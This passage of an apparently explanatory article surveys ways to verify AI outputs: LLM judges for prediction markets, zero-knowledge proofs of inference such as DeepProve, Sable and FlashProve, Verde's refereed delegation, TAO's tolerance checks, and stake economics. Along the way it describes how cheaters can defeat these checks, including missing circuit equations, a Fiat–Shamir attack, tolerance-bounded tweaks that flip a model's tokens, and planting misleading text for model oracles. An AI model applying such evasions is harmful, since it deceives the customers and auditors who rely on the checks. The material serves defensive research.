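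Polymarket also says that only 0.2 per cent of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. The typical bet is therefore unlikely to reach a vote, but disputes seem to be concentrated in markets with more trading. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed markets by October 2025, with $972 million in trading, or about $1.7 million each. ACDC's totals work out at about $125,000 per market. The two counts cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

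UMA's designers argue that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than an attacker could win. But an attacker may already own the tokens, and needs fewer of them when other holders don't vote. The penalty has a deeper weakness. A deposit deters cheating when an independent check might expose it, but here the vote itself is the check. If a dishonest group wins, it pays nothing and the honest minority pays the penalty.

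Kalshi, an American competitor, has its own staff decide market outcomes instead. Its customers must trust one company, but they know which company it is, and a regulator supervises it.

### Would a model judge better?

A model holds no bets, but whoever chooses the model and its instructions might. Wen and colleagues had five models search the web for information available before each UMA vote and then decide 259 disputed markets. The best model matched UMA's final ruling in 89.6 per cent of cases, and the worst in 71.4 per cent. These figures measure agreement with UMA's voters, not accuracy, so if a large token holder pushed through a wrong answer, a model that got the facts right was counted as wrong.

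Most markets are easier than these. Allen and colleagues cite a Chainlink Labs test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, settled 1,660 Polymarket questions with 89.3 per cent accuracy, and 99.7 per cent on sports. People who propose answers through UMA are right 98.2 per cent of the time. The test may overstate the model's accuracy, because it covered only markets with over $100,000 in trading, which the press tends to cover well, and some of the answers may have been in the model's training data. Newer models would probably do better, though.

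The usual reply is to ask several models and take the majority answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis by Kota (2026), tested this on 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each read the same set of up to ten web sources and answered yes or no. (The thesis identifies OpenAI's model as GPT-5 nano in the text but as GPT-4o in the tables.) Individually, the models were right between 81.2 and 82.4 per cent of the time. The majority was right 82.9 per cent of the time, about half a percentage point more than the best single model.

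If the models had made their mistakes independently, the gain would have been much larger. Suppose each is wrong with probability e = 0.18. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.086

so the majority would be right about 91 per cent of the time. In fact the models tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77 per cent of the time. Kota's figures imply that all three gave the same wrong answer to about 114 questions. Independent errors at the same rates would have produced about seven.

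Some of these shared mistakes came from gaps in the sources. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of a comedy show. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Other mistakes came from the models reasoning in the same way. One question was whether a new law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models identified this but still answered no, because no source explicitly stated that the bill had become law.

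Kota gave all the models the same sources to compare how they reason. Models that searched for themselves might share fewer errors. But a contract that names one newspaper makes every oracle depend on that newspaper. Adding oracles doesn't fix this, because a committee's threshold protects against members who lie but not against an error that honest members share. If an article is wrong, ten honest servers that fetch it will all report the same mistake. The same happens when ten newspapers reprint one mistaken agency report.

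Letting the models debate did not help either. After they read each other's reasoning and voted again, accuracy was only 76.1 per cent. Most of the gap of about 80 questions must have arisen before the debate, because the models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. These numbers don't support Kota's explanation that persuasive but wrong arguments were to blame.

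Several models are more useful for flagging doubtful answers. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58 per cent of the time. When they agreed and were highly confident, they were right on 97.9 per cent of 563 questions. Kota suggests settling only this group automatically. The other 53 per cent of questions would go to human judges, who on Polymarket are UMA's token holders. However, nobody was trying to fool the models in this test, and a bettor who plants misleading text would be trying to produce a confident, unanimous answer.

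## DeepProve: proving that a language model produced an output

When a betting contract takes an answer from outside the blockchain, the bettors cannot tell whether anyone ran the promised model. Customers of a hosted chatbot have the same problem, and they cannot rerun the request because the weights are secret. A zero-knowledge proof that y = f(W, x), meaning that model f with weights W produced output y from input x, lets customers check the answer on an ordinary computer against the provider's published commitment to W, without seeing W.

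*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving that a language model produced an output. It works for two models, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and Google's newer Gemma 3. Most of the team works at Lagrange Labs, a company that develops zero-knowledge proofs. DeepProve combines the sum-check protocol with lookup arguments, as do most recent competing systems. Both techniques use random tests to check a long calculation with far less work than repeating it.

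### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product. Suppose a server claims that C = AB. The verifier picks a list of random numbers r, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with Cr.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the server returns a matrix C whose last entry is 13. With r = (1, 5), the verifier gets Br = (2, 16) and A(Br) = (34, 70). But Cr = (34, 75), so the verifier catches the error. The verifier would have missed it only if the second number in r had been zero. In general, if the verifier draws each number in r at random from a set of size |F|, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|F|.

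Freivalds' check takes roughly 2,100 times fewer multiplications than the full matrix product for one weight matrix in Qwen2.5-32B, the open model that *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses as a running example. The matrix measures 5,120 by 27,648. Multiplying it by the data for 4,096 tokens takes about 580 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 280 million.

But to compute Br the verifier needs B, which here is the secret weights, and it would also need every intermediate matrix in the model. The sum-check protocol removes both requirements.

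### Sum-check by hand

Suppose a tiny part of a model multiplies the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 by the inputs 2, 5, 3, 6 and adds the results. The total is 2 + 10 + 9 + 24 = 45, and the prover wants to convince a verifier of this. All the arithmetic uses a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to 100, where results wrap around at 101 like hours on a clock.

The two parties label the four positions with two bits, (x, y). The formula W(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives the four weights at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and A(x, y) = 2 + x + 3y gives the four inputs. Let g(x, y) be their product. The prover claims that g adds up to 45 over the four positions. The formulas also have values at points like (7, 10), which correspond to no weight or input, and the protocol relies on these extra points.

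1. The prover adds up g over both values of y and leaves x open. This gives s₁(x) = 4x² + 17x + 12, which the prover sends. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 12 + 33 = 45.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 7. Since s₁(7) = 327, which wraps round to 24, the prover must now show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 24.
3. The prover sends s₂(y) = g(7, y) = 3y² + 54y + 34. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 34 + 91 = 125, which wraps round to 24.
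4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 10. Since s₂(10) = 874, which wraps round to 66, only one thing remains to check, namely that g(7, 10) = 66. It does, because W(7, 10) = 25, A(7, 10) = 39, and 25 × 39 = 975 wraps round to 66.

Suppose the prover claims a total of 46. The true s₁ would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 4x² + 18x + 12. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at two points at most, so they will probably differ at the verifier's random x. At x = 7 the false polynomial gives 31 instead of 24, and the prover now has a new false claim to defend. In each round, at most two of the 101 possible values of x would let the prover escape, and if the verifier never picks one, the last check fails.

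For a polynomial in n variables with degree at most d in each, a false claim passes with probability at most nd/|F|. In the example this is 4/101, or about 4 per cent, which is too high for practical use. Real systems draw their random values from a far larger field. Sable's has about 2^124 elements, so a false claim about a sum of a billion terms, with 30 variables and degree 3, passes with probability at most 90/2^124, or about 4 in 10^36. The verifier's work grows only with the number of rounds, and doubling the number of terms adds one round.

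The final check still requires W(7, 10) and A(7, 10). The inputs A are usually the output of the model's previous layer, so the prover claims a value for A(7, 10) and runs another sum-check to prove it. The prover repeats this backwards through the model until it reaches the prompt, which the customer knows.

The prover uses the commitment to support its claimed value for W(7, 10). In Sable, the provider expands the weights with an error-correcting code, then commits to the expanded list with a Merkle tree. The code turns any two different sets of weights into lists that differ in more than half of their entries. The verifier opens entries at random places and checks that they fit the claimed value. Each proof opens every column of weights at 153 places.

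The protocol as described leaks information. In the example, s₁(0) = 12 reveals the sum of the first two products. Zero-knowledge systems mask such values by adding random numbers to the messages, but Sable does not. Solberg calculates that a client could recover every weight after about 19,000 proofs, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

### Whole numbers and lookup tables

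A finite field has no fractions, so the provider first has to convert the model to whole numbers, using fixed-point arithmetic. With a scale of 128, a weight of 0.73 becomes 93. In Sable, each weight is a whole number between −127 and 127, and each column of a matrix has its own scale. The prover adds up the products exactly, then divides by a power of two and rounds.

The prover also has to prove that it rounded correctly. To show that 1,000 divided by 64 is 15 when rounded down, the prover supplies the remainder, 40, and the verifier checks that 1,000 = 15 × 64 + 40. The proof must also show that the remainder is between 0 and 63. Otherwise, the prover could claim a quotient of 14 with a remainder of 104.

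Steps that are not just additions and multiplications are harder to prove. The best known is softmax, which a model uses to decide how much attention to pay to each earlier token. It raises the number e to the power of each token's score and divides the results by their total. For two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the prover in Sable subtracts each score from the higher one, which gives 0 and 1, and looks up both differences in a table of exponentials multiplied by 1,024. The entries are 1,024 and 377, so the two tokens get about 73 and 27 per cent of the attention. The prover uses a second table for the division.

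A lookup argument proves that every pair of numbers the prover used is a row in the public table. To do this, the method in Sable, called LogUp, first combines each pair into a single number with a random multiplier. Suppose the table then holds 1, 2 and 5, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 5. The prover states how often each entry occurs, and the verifier checks the identity

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5)

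at a random Z. If the prover had used a 3, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 3), which no combination of table entries can match. Sum-check lets the verifier test this without reading the lookups one by one.

*NANOZK* describes another proof system that uses tables for softmax and similar steps, and reports no measurable loss of accuracy on models the size of GPT-2.

### Letting a hash ask the questions

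So far the verifier has had to be online to choose the random numbers. A provider with millions of customers would rather attach a finished proof that anyone can check later. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed the standard solution in 1986. The prover hashes everything sent up to that point and uses the result in place of the verifier's random number. In the example, the value 7 would come from a hash of the claim, the commitment and s₁. The verifier repeats the hash to confirm the value.

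The order matters because a prover who knew the 7 in advance could choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one there. The hash must therefore cover every earlier message. If a programmer leaves one out, the prover may be able to change it after seeing the challenge.

A cheating prover can also retry without anyone seeing the failures, and in the toy example about one attempt in 25 succeeds. A non-interactive proof therefore needs a much smaller error than an interactive one. Solberg gives Sable an error of 2^−103 per attempt, which includes the effect of a small puzzle that adds computation to each attempt. A cheat who made 2^64 attempts would have about a one in 550 billion chance of succeeding.

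### DeepProve's speed

Researchers first used these methods on image classifiers. Solberg reports that zkLLM (2024) can prove an inference by a language model with up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), focuses on GPT-2 and, according to Solberg, proves an inference in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Gailly and colleagues, however, describe zkGPT as a partial implementation that handles a single token, and say that zkLLM covers only particular components, such as softmax.

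DeepProve proves GPT-2's output at about 174 tokens a minute and Gemma 3's at about 86, and checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work. They reached 1,855 tokens a minute by dividing the proof among several machines. GPT-2 comes in versions with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and Gemma 3 in versions with 270 million to 27 billion, all small by today's standards.

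Part of the gain comes from proving the whole output once the model has finished writing it, as both DeepProve and Sable do. The model generates text token by token, but a single pass over the complete text can compute its prediction at every position. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200, the prover handles one pass over 1,199 positions instead of 200 separate steps.

Ordinary serving is still far faster. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* reports more than 1,000 tokens a second for each user, with a 400-billion-weight model running on eight of the company's chips. DeepProve's rate for Gemma 3 works out to 1.4 tokens a second, about 700 times slower on a much smaller model. The distributed version reaches 31. NVIDIA set its record to advertise its hardware, but a more typical service would still be much faster than DeepProve.

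### Larger models

In November 2026, the same month that Sable appeared, Anthropic's security researchers released a prototype called FlashProve with collaborators at several universities and the proof company StarkWare. FlashProve proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, the same model NVIDIA used for its record. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that swaps models to save money and help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

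| System | Reported by | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2; Gemma 3 | 2.9; 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Help Net Security | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 | 17 to 21 s | Yes |
| Sable | Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 44 | 19 s | No |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prover in Anthropic's test ran on a single H100, a common data-centre chip. It could handle such a large model because Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, in this case about 17 billion weights. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, while the text itself would take up a few kilobytes.

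The rate of 110 tokens a second includes the prompt, and in the main test each proof confirmed only one generated token, the one that followed a window of up to 1,024 tokens. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers also checked every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, adds that this second method uses a looser test than whether the model would have chosen exactly that token. The prover reaches its top speed by working on 24 requests at once, and a full batch then takes about three minutes and 40 seconds, so a customer would get the answer long before the proof.

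FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much chip time as ordinary software does to read the same text. For Sable, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its whole-number model, and Solberg prices the proof for a request of 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. These multiples are much smaller than the thousandfold or more that Anchuri and colleagues described as usual, but they are still too large for a provider to prove every request. Proving one request in a thousand would be affordable, since even a 95-fold cost would add less than 10 per cent to the bill. The provider would have to commit to each answer before learning which ones it must prove.

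Proof times are nevertheless falling fast. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At its top rate, FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds.

Some published speeds deserve more confidence than others. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by mid-August 2026 Attestable had published nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test and had not said which proof system it uses, so nobody could review that system's security. DeepProve's paper was peer reviewed, and Anthropic and Solberg have both published their code.

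Proof size is a separate problem. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is about 135 MiB, which an auditor can handle but a phone user would not want to download with each answer. One remedy is recursion, in which the prover makes a second, smaller proof that the first passes the verifier's checks. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies this to a DeepSeek model and produces constant-size proofs. Other teams divide the work into parts. *NANOZK* produces a separate proof for each layer, and Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, build proofs from reusable operations so that a new model does not need a new system.

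*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends such proofs to AI agents, which call a model repeatedly and act on its answers. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

### What a valid proof establishes

When a verifier accepts, the provider has shown that some weights W match the published commitment and that the function f, run with those weights on input x, gives output y. Because the commitment is binding, the provider cannot switch to other weights for the next customer. The value of this guarantee depends on where the commitment came from and on how f, x and y are defined.

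For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the released files. For a closed model, customers have to get it from the provider, and the proofs then show only that the same weights produced every output. But if outside evaluators recorded the commitment when they tested the model, customers can check that they are getting the same model.

Solberg defines the input in Sable as the full sequence of tokens, including any system prompt, so a provider cannot add hidden instructions. The statement being proved also specifies when the model should stop. Otherwise a provider could cut an answer short and still have a valid proof, since the first half of a correct output is itself correct. Solberg says FlashProve has this weakness. When the software picks tokens at random, Sable derives the random choices partly from a number the customer supplies, which prevents the provider from trying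 many answers and sending the one it prefers. The provider could still refuse requests until a customer's number suits it, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

The function f raises a bigger difficulty. The proof covers a whole-number version of the model, but providers normally serve a floating-point version, which can choose different tokens. On a standard set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different most likely token from the usual 16-bit model at 13.7 per cent of positions. FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another.

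These differences add up over a whole reply. If 6.8 per cent of tokens differed independently, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports that when Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies from the ordinary model with the whole-number version, none matched at every position. A provider who honestly served the ordinary model could therefore almost never prove a whole reply exactly.

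The obvious solution is to serve the whole-number model itself, so that customers get exactly the model in the proof. The loss of quality may be acceptable. Solberg's whole-number versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a common test of general knowledge and another of school mathematics. Gailly and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy in DeepProve. But the provider would have to give up software that its engineers have tuned for speed on floating-point hardware.

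In the preprint *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) proposes keeping the ordinary model and proving only random samples of its computation, within a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer without being caught. Song also notes a privacy problem with proving the whole-number version of an answer from the ordinary model. The attempt will sometimes fail, and the failures reveal something about the model because they depend on hidden numbers inside it.

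A valid proof does not show that the weights are good. If a developer has trained a backdoor into the model, the provider can still prove that the model produced the harmful outputs. A proof also does not show how the provider got the answer. Song points out that these proofs show that the provider has a correct record of the computation, whichever chip produced it. In 2026, Hollow-LLM showed that an accepted proof does not guarantee that the provider did the declared amount of computation. This matters little to a customer who wants the right answer, but it would matter to anyone who used such proofs to measure how much computing a data centre does.

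### How a false statement can still pass

The error bounds apply to the protocol as specified. To implement it, a programmer has to translate the model into a long list of equations, called a circuit, and the proof shows only that these equations hold. If an equation is missing, as with the remainder of 104 in the earlier example, a false answer can satisfy all the others. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the missing equation, because an honest prover's answers are correct with or without it. Solberg proves that, for each building block of Sable, only one output satisfies the equations.

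Wrapping round can also cause errors. In the toy field, 146 and 45 are the same number, so a prover could pass one off as the other. Sable's field has about two billion elements for ordinary values, and adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can produce a total of over 500 million, which is close to the limit. Its equations must therefore include bounds that keep every number small enough not to wrap round.

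The lookup argument has a subtler version of the same flaw. If a prover looks up the same value exactly p times, where p is the size of the field, and that value is not in the table, the p identical fractions add up to zero and the check does not detect the false value. This would be unlikely to matter for a small model, but a Sable proof for 16,384 tokens contains about 700 billion lookups, several hundred times p. Solberg prevents this by dividing the lookups into groups of fewer than p.

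Anthropic addressed such risks with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The team used Lean to prove that the FlashProve protocol is sound and to write a slow verifier. A faster verifier in C++ has given the same results as the slow one in every test, but has no such proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system. The program that produces the proofs has no formal checks. Errors in that program could reveal the model's weights, but could not make a correct verifier accept a false statement. Infobae adds that the time taken to produce a proof could also leak information about the weights.

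The most serious recent finding is a weakness in the Fiat–Shamir step. In 2025 the cryptographers Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how a cheating prover could get a widely used type of proof system to accept false statements. The system was based on GKR, a protocol that runs sum-check through a circuit layer by layer, much as inference proofs run it through a model. The attack works because a real hash function is a program, so a circuit can contain it, and the computation being proved can then calculate in advance the challenges meant to test it. Security arguments usually rule this out by assuming that the hash function is a source of perfectly random numbers.

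They showed that such a circuit exists whatever hash function the designers choose. They also showed that any ordinary circuit has a counterpart that computes the same function but for which a dishonest prover can prove any output. Someone therefore has to inspect how a circuit is built to establish that it is safe, because checking that it gives the right answers isn't enough.

The simplest repair is to choose a hash function too complex for the circuit to compute. In the same year, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another repair that combines the hash with a new kind of computing puzzle. They proved in an idealised model that the known form of the attack fails against it, but this does not rule out other attacks.

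The attack requires a circuit built for it, so the danger depends on who supplies the circuit. Sable's error figure assumes an ideal hash function and does not cover this kind of attack. However, Solberg requires a public registry, never the provider, to publish a fingerprint of everything in the computation except the weights. For an open model, anyone can recompute that fingerprint from the published files. If a provider keeps its model secret and writes its own circuit, customers need an independent expert to examine the circuit before they can rely on the proofs.

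## Verde: a referee settles which of two results is right

Proving a large model's output still takes dozens of times as much computation as running the model. Paying a second company to run the same model on the same input only doubles the computation. If the two answers match, the client accepts them. If they differ, at least one is wrong, and the client must find out which, usually without a computer powerful enough to run the model.

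Cryptographers call the solution refereed delegation. A referee finds one small step on which the two providers disagree and recomputes only that step. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed the method for ordinary programs in the early 2010s. In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues adapt it to neural networks. Most of the team works at Gensyn, a company that develops ways to run machine learning on strangers' computers.

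Verde guarantees the correct result as long as at least one of the hired providers is honest. The referee can be the client, or in principle a smart contract. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the method requires every provider to have the weights and the input. It therefore suits open models, or a company willing to put its own model on rented computers.

### Finding the step in dispute

Suppose a computation has eight steps. Each provider hashes the state of the computation after every step, which commits it to those states. The providers agree on the starting state but disagree on state 8. The referee asks both for the hash of state 4, and the hashes match. The hashes of state 6 differ, and so do those of state 5. Since the providers agree on state 4 but not on state 5, one of them got step 5 wrong. The referee carries out step 5 from state 4 and checks whose hash matches the result.

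Each question halves the stretch that contains the disputed step, so a computation of 2^30 steps (about a billion) needs 30 rounds. Doubling the computation's length adds one round. Anchuri and colleagues also present a version for two competing servers, which likewise takes a logarithmic number of rounds.

Inventing hashes during the search does not help a dishonest provider. The search always ends at a step whose starting state the honest provider has accepted, so that state is correct. When the referee computes the next state, only the honest provider's hash can match it.

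Verde replaces the binary search with a faster search. Hashes are small, so each provider can send up to about a hundred at once, and the referee finds the first that differs. If each round divides the disputed steps into a hundred parts, five rounds are enough to search 2^30 steps.

Making the hashes takes longer than sending them. For a model with eight billion weights, hashing the weights and the other numbers that training needs takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. The providers therefore save only some of the states during a long training run, and if there is a dispute, they redo the relevant stretch to recover the missing ones. They redo less than 6 per cent of the work with 20 saved states at each level, and less than 1.1 per cent with 100, though saving 100 requires several terabytes of storage.

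The first search ends at one update of the weights in training, or one pass through the model in inference. Either is still too much work for a small referee, so Verde searches again among the operators, such as individual matrix multiplications and additions. For each operator, the provider records the operation and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The commitment to the whole step is a Merkle tree over these records, so a provider cannot switch to different numbers between the two searches.

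At the first operator where the records differ, the providers may disagree about three things:

- **The operation.** The referee knows the structure of the model and looks up which operation belongs there.
- **An input.** The referee asks for a Merkle proof that the input came from the agreed starting state, or checks it against the recorded output of an earlier operator. Only the honest provider's value will pass.
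- **The output.** The referee recomputes the operator from the agreed inputs.

The referee has to do some of the model's arithmetic only when the disagreement is about the output, and that arithmetic takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a large matrix product into pieces that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory.

In Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, the company says that it already uses Verde in Judge, its system for AI evaluations.

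### Why honest computers disagree

Verde works only if honest computers get identical results, because a difference of one bit produces a completely different hash. With ordinary software, two honest providers would often get different results because of rounding. The referee would recompute the first step where they differ on its own chip, and could then rule against an honest provider for using a different kind of chip.

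The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because the computer rounds after each addition. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order can still affect the last ones.

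A graphics chip adds up thousands of numbers by dividing them among many small processors and then combining the subtotals. Different chips divide the numbers differently, so they round at different points. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), another Gensyn project, lists further causes of differing results. Some chips multiply and add in one instruction and round once, while others use two and round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. Chips from different makers also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

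The "deterministic" setting in most machine-learning software makes a computer repeat its own results, but doesn't make two different chips produce the same results.

### Fixing the order of operations

Verde's solution is RepOps, a software library that performs the arithmetic in the same order on every chip. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum. RepOps adds up the terms of each entry one after another, but preserves much of the chip's parallelism by letting it work on many entries at once, in any order. The current version also avoids the combined multiply-and-add instruction, treats extremely small numbers as zero on every chip because Apple's chips do, and computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

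Arun and colleagues measured how much longer models took with RepOps than with standard software on the same NVIDIA chip:

| Model | Chip | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
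| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

For the largest model, inference takes about twice as long, and two providers have to run it, so the client pays for roughly four times the computation of a single ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times the original computation. By that estimate, Verde needed far less computation than cryptographic proofs in 2025.

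The advantage now looks smaller. The measurements compare RepOps with standard software that also uses 32-bit numbers, but most providers use 16 bits or fewer because that is much faster. When Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion weights, reproducible 16-bit arithmetic was 12 times slower than standard 16-bit software on one machine with eight chips. They switched to 8-bit whole numbers, which made training about seven times slower on one machine and five times slower on six. If inference slowed down as much as 16-bit training did, two runs would take about 24 times the computing time of one ordinary run. That is still less than FlashProve's 70 to 95 times, but a proof keeps the weights secret and does not depend on anyone's honesty.

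Other teams report exact agreement with much less overhead. *CertiSum* (2026) describes training in a 4-bit format that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips and is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieves identical results on three types of chip, though only for a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Sable and FlashProve instead use whole numbers throughout, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. The engine in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) produced language model outputs with the same hash on two very different families of processors.

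The overhead of reproducibility may therefore depend mostly on engineering. But all these methods require every provider to use the same special software, and providers have spent years tuning their own.

### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets providers keep their ordinary software and accepts results that are close enough. The provider posts a commitment to its answer, and anyone can rerun the model and object within a set time. This is called optimistic verification because the system treats an answer as right unless someone objects. A dispute leads to a search like Verde's, except that the challenger looks for the first part of the model where the two results differ by more than a tolerance.

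The tolerance can come from theory. When a computer adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) × 2^−24

times the sum of their sizes, ignoring signs. For 4,096 numbers, this is about one part in 4,000. Rounding errors usually cancel out to some extent, so if they behave like independent random errors, the bound grows only with the square root of n. Yao and colleagues use 4√n × 2^−24, which is 16 times smaller in this example and should hold at least 99.93 per cent of the time.

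Measured tolerances are tighter still. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of NVIDIA chip, recorded the largest differences for each operator, and multiplied them by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

Yao and colleagues tested how much cheating this allows by altering numbers inside the models as far as the tolerance permitted, trying to force a particular wrong output. With the worst-case theoretical bound, they succeeded in 6 to 13 per cent of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B, and in up to 59 per cent on BERT-large, an older text model. The square-root bound reduced this to at most 2.4 per cent on Qwen3-8B and zero on BERT-large. With the measured tolerances, every attempt failed, and none of 1,000 honest runs led to a false dispute.

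The lack of successful attacks offers limited reassurance, because most of the target tokens were very unlikely to begin with. Yao and colleagues chose them at random from broad bands of the vocabulary. On Qwen3-8B, the model's preferred token typically led the target by around 20 points on the model's internal scale. With the safety factor of three, the failed attacks still cut this lead by about two points on average, which changes the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities by a factor of about seven. If a cheat can shift a close rival as far as a remote one, they could turn a "yes" into a "no" when the model is only 80 per cent sure.

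Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for choosing between tokens with nearly equal scores. This would help, but a cheat could still alter the scores just enough to control whether the rule applies.

A tolerance works much better against a provider that only wants to save money, because swapping in a smaller model or secretly rounding the weights usually changes the results by far more than rounding errors do. TAO also adds very little work for honest providers, slowing Qwen3-8B by only 0.3 per cent. In a dispute, the challenger does between 0.4 and 1.2 times the work of running the model once.

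However, TAO needs more trust than Verde. When a result falls within the theoretical bound but outside the measured tolerance, a committee recomputes the operator and votes, so most of its members must be honest. Verde's referee can do the arithmetic itself and get a definite answer. Someone also has to keep TAO's tolerances up to date, because new chips or software may round differently enough to cause false disputes.

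### How large the stake must be

Running every request twice is expensive, so most commercial designs check only a few. Gensyn proposes such spot checks for training, with a penalty far above the payment for the job. A provider that saves g per answer by cheating, and forfeits a stake S if caught, loses money on average only if pS > (1 − p)g, where p is the probability of being caught. The stake must therefore be more than 99 times g if p is 1 per cent, or more than 19 times g if p is 5 per cent.

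Many services pay the provider on delivery, before any check, so a provider that cheats keeps the saving g even if it is caught later. Deterring it then requires a stake S such that pS > g, so when p is 1 per cent the stake must be more than 100 times g. Paying before the check barely changes the stake required, but the share of the stake that a caught provider loses matters much more.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) point out in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that several services take only part of the stake. Suppose a service takes a fifth of the remaining stake each time it catches a provider cheating, and requires a stake of 500g so that the first penalty is 100g. A provider that always cheats is caught about once in a hundred answers, by which time it has saved 100g. It breaks even the first time, but the next penalty is only 80g, and the one after that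 is 64g. By the tenth penalty, the provider has saved about 1,000g and lost 446g.

Shang and colleagues estimate that providers at three such services could increase their income by 1.5 to 8 per cent in this way. The gain is modest because they assume that providers leave after a few weeks on average; providers that stay longer would gain more. Removing a provider whose stake has become too small hardly helps, because by then the provider has already made most of the profit.

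Taking the whole stake at the first offence closes the gap. This is reasonable if honest providers always get identical results, but harsh if rounding differences can make an honest provider fail a check. Shang and colleagues propose checking a provider more often after a failure, increasing the penalties for a bad record, and delaying withdrawals of the stake. In their simulations, these measures reduced the profit from cheating by 31 to 54 per cent.

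### If nobody cheats, nobody is paid to look

These calculations take the probability of a check as given, but somebody has to do the checking. If checkers earn money only by catching cheats, they earn nothing when no one cheats, so they stop checking. Providers can then cheat without being caught. This is called the verifier's dilemma.

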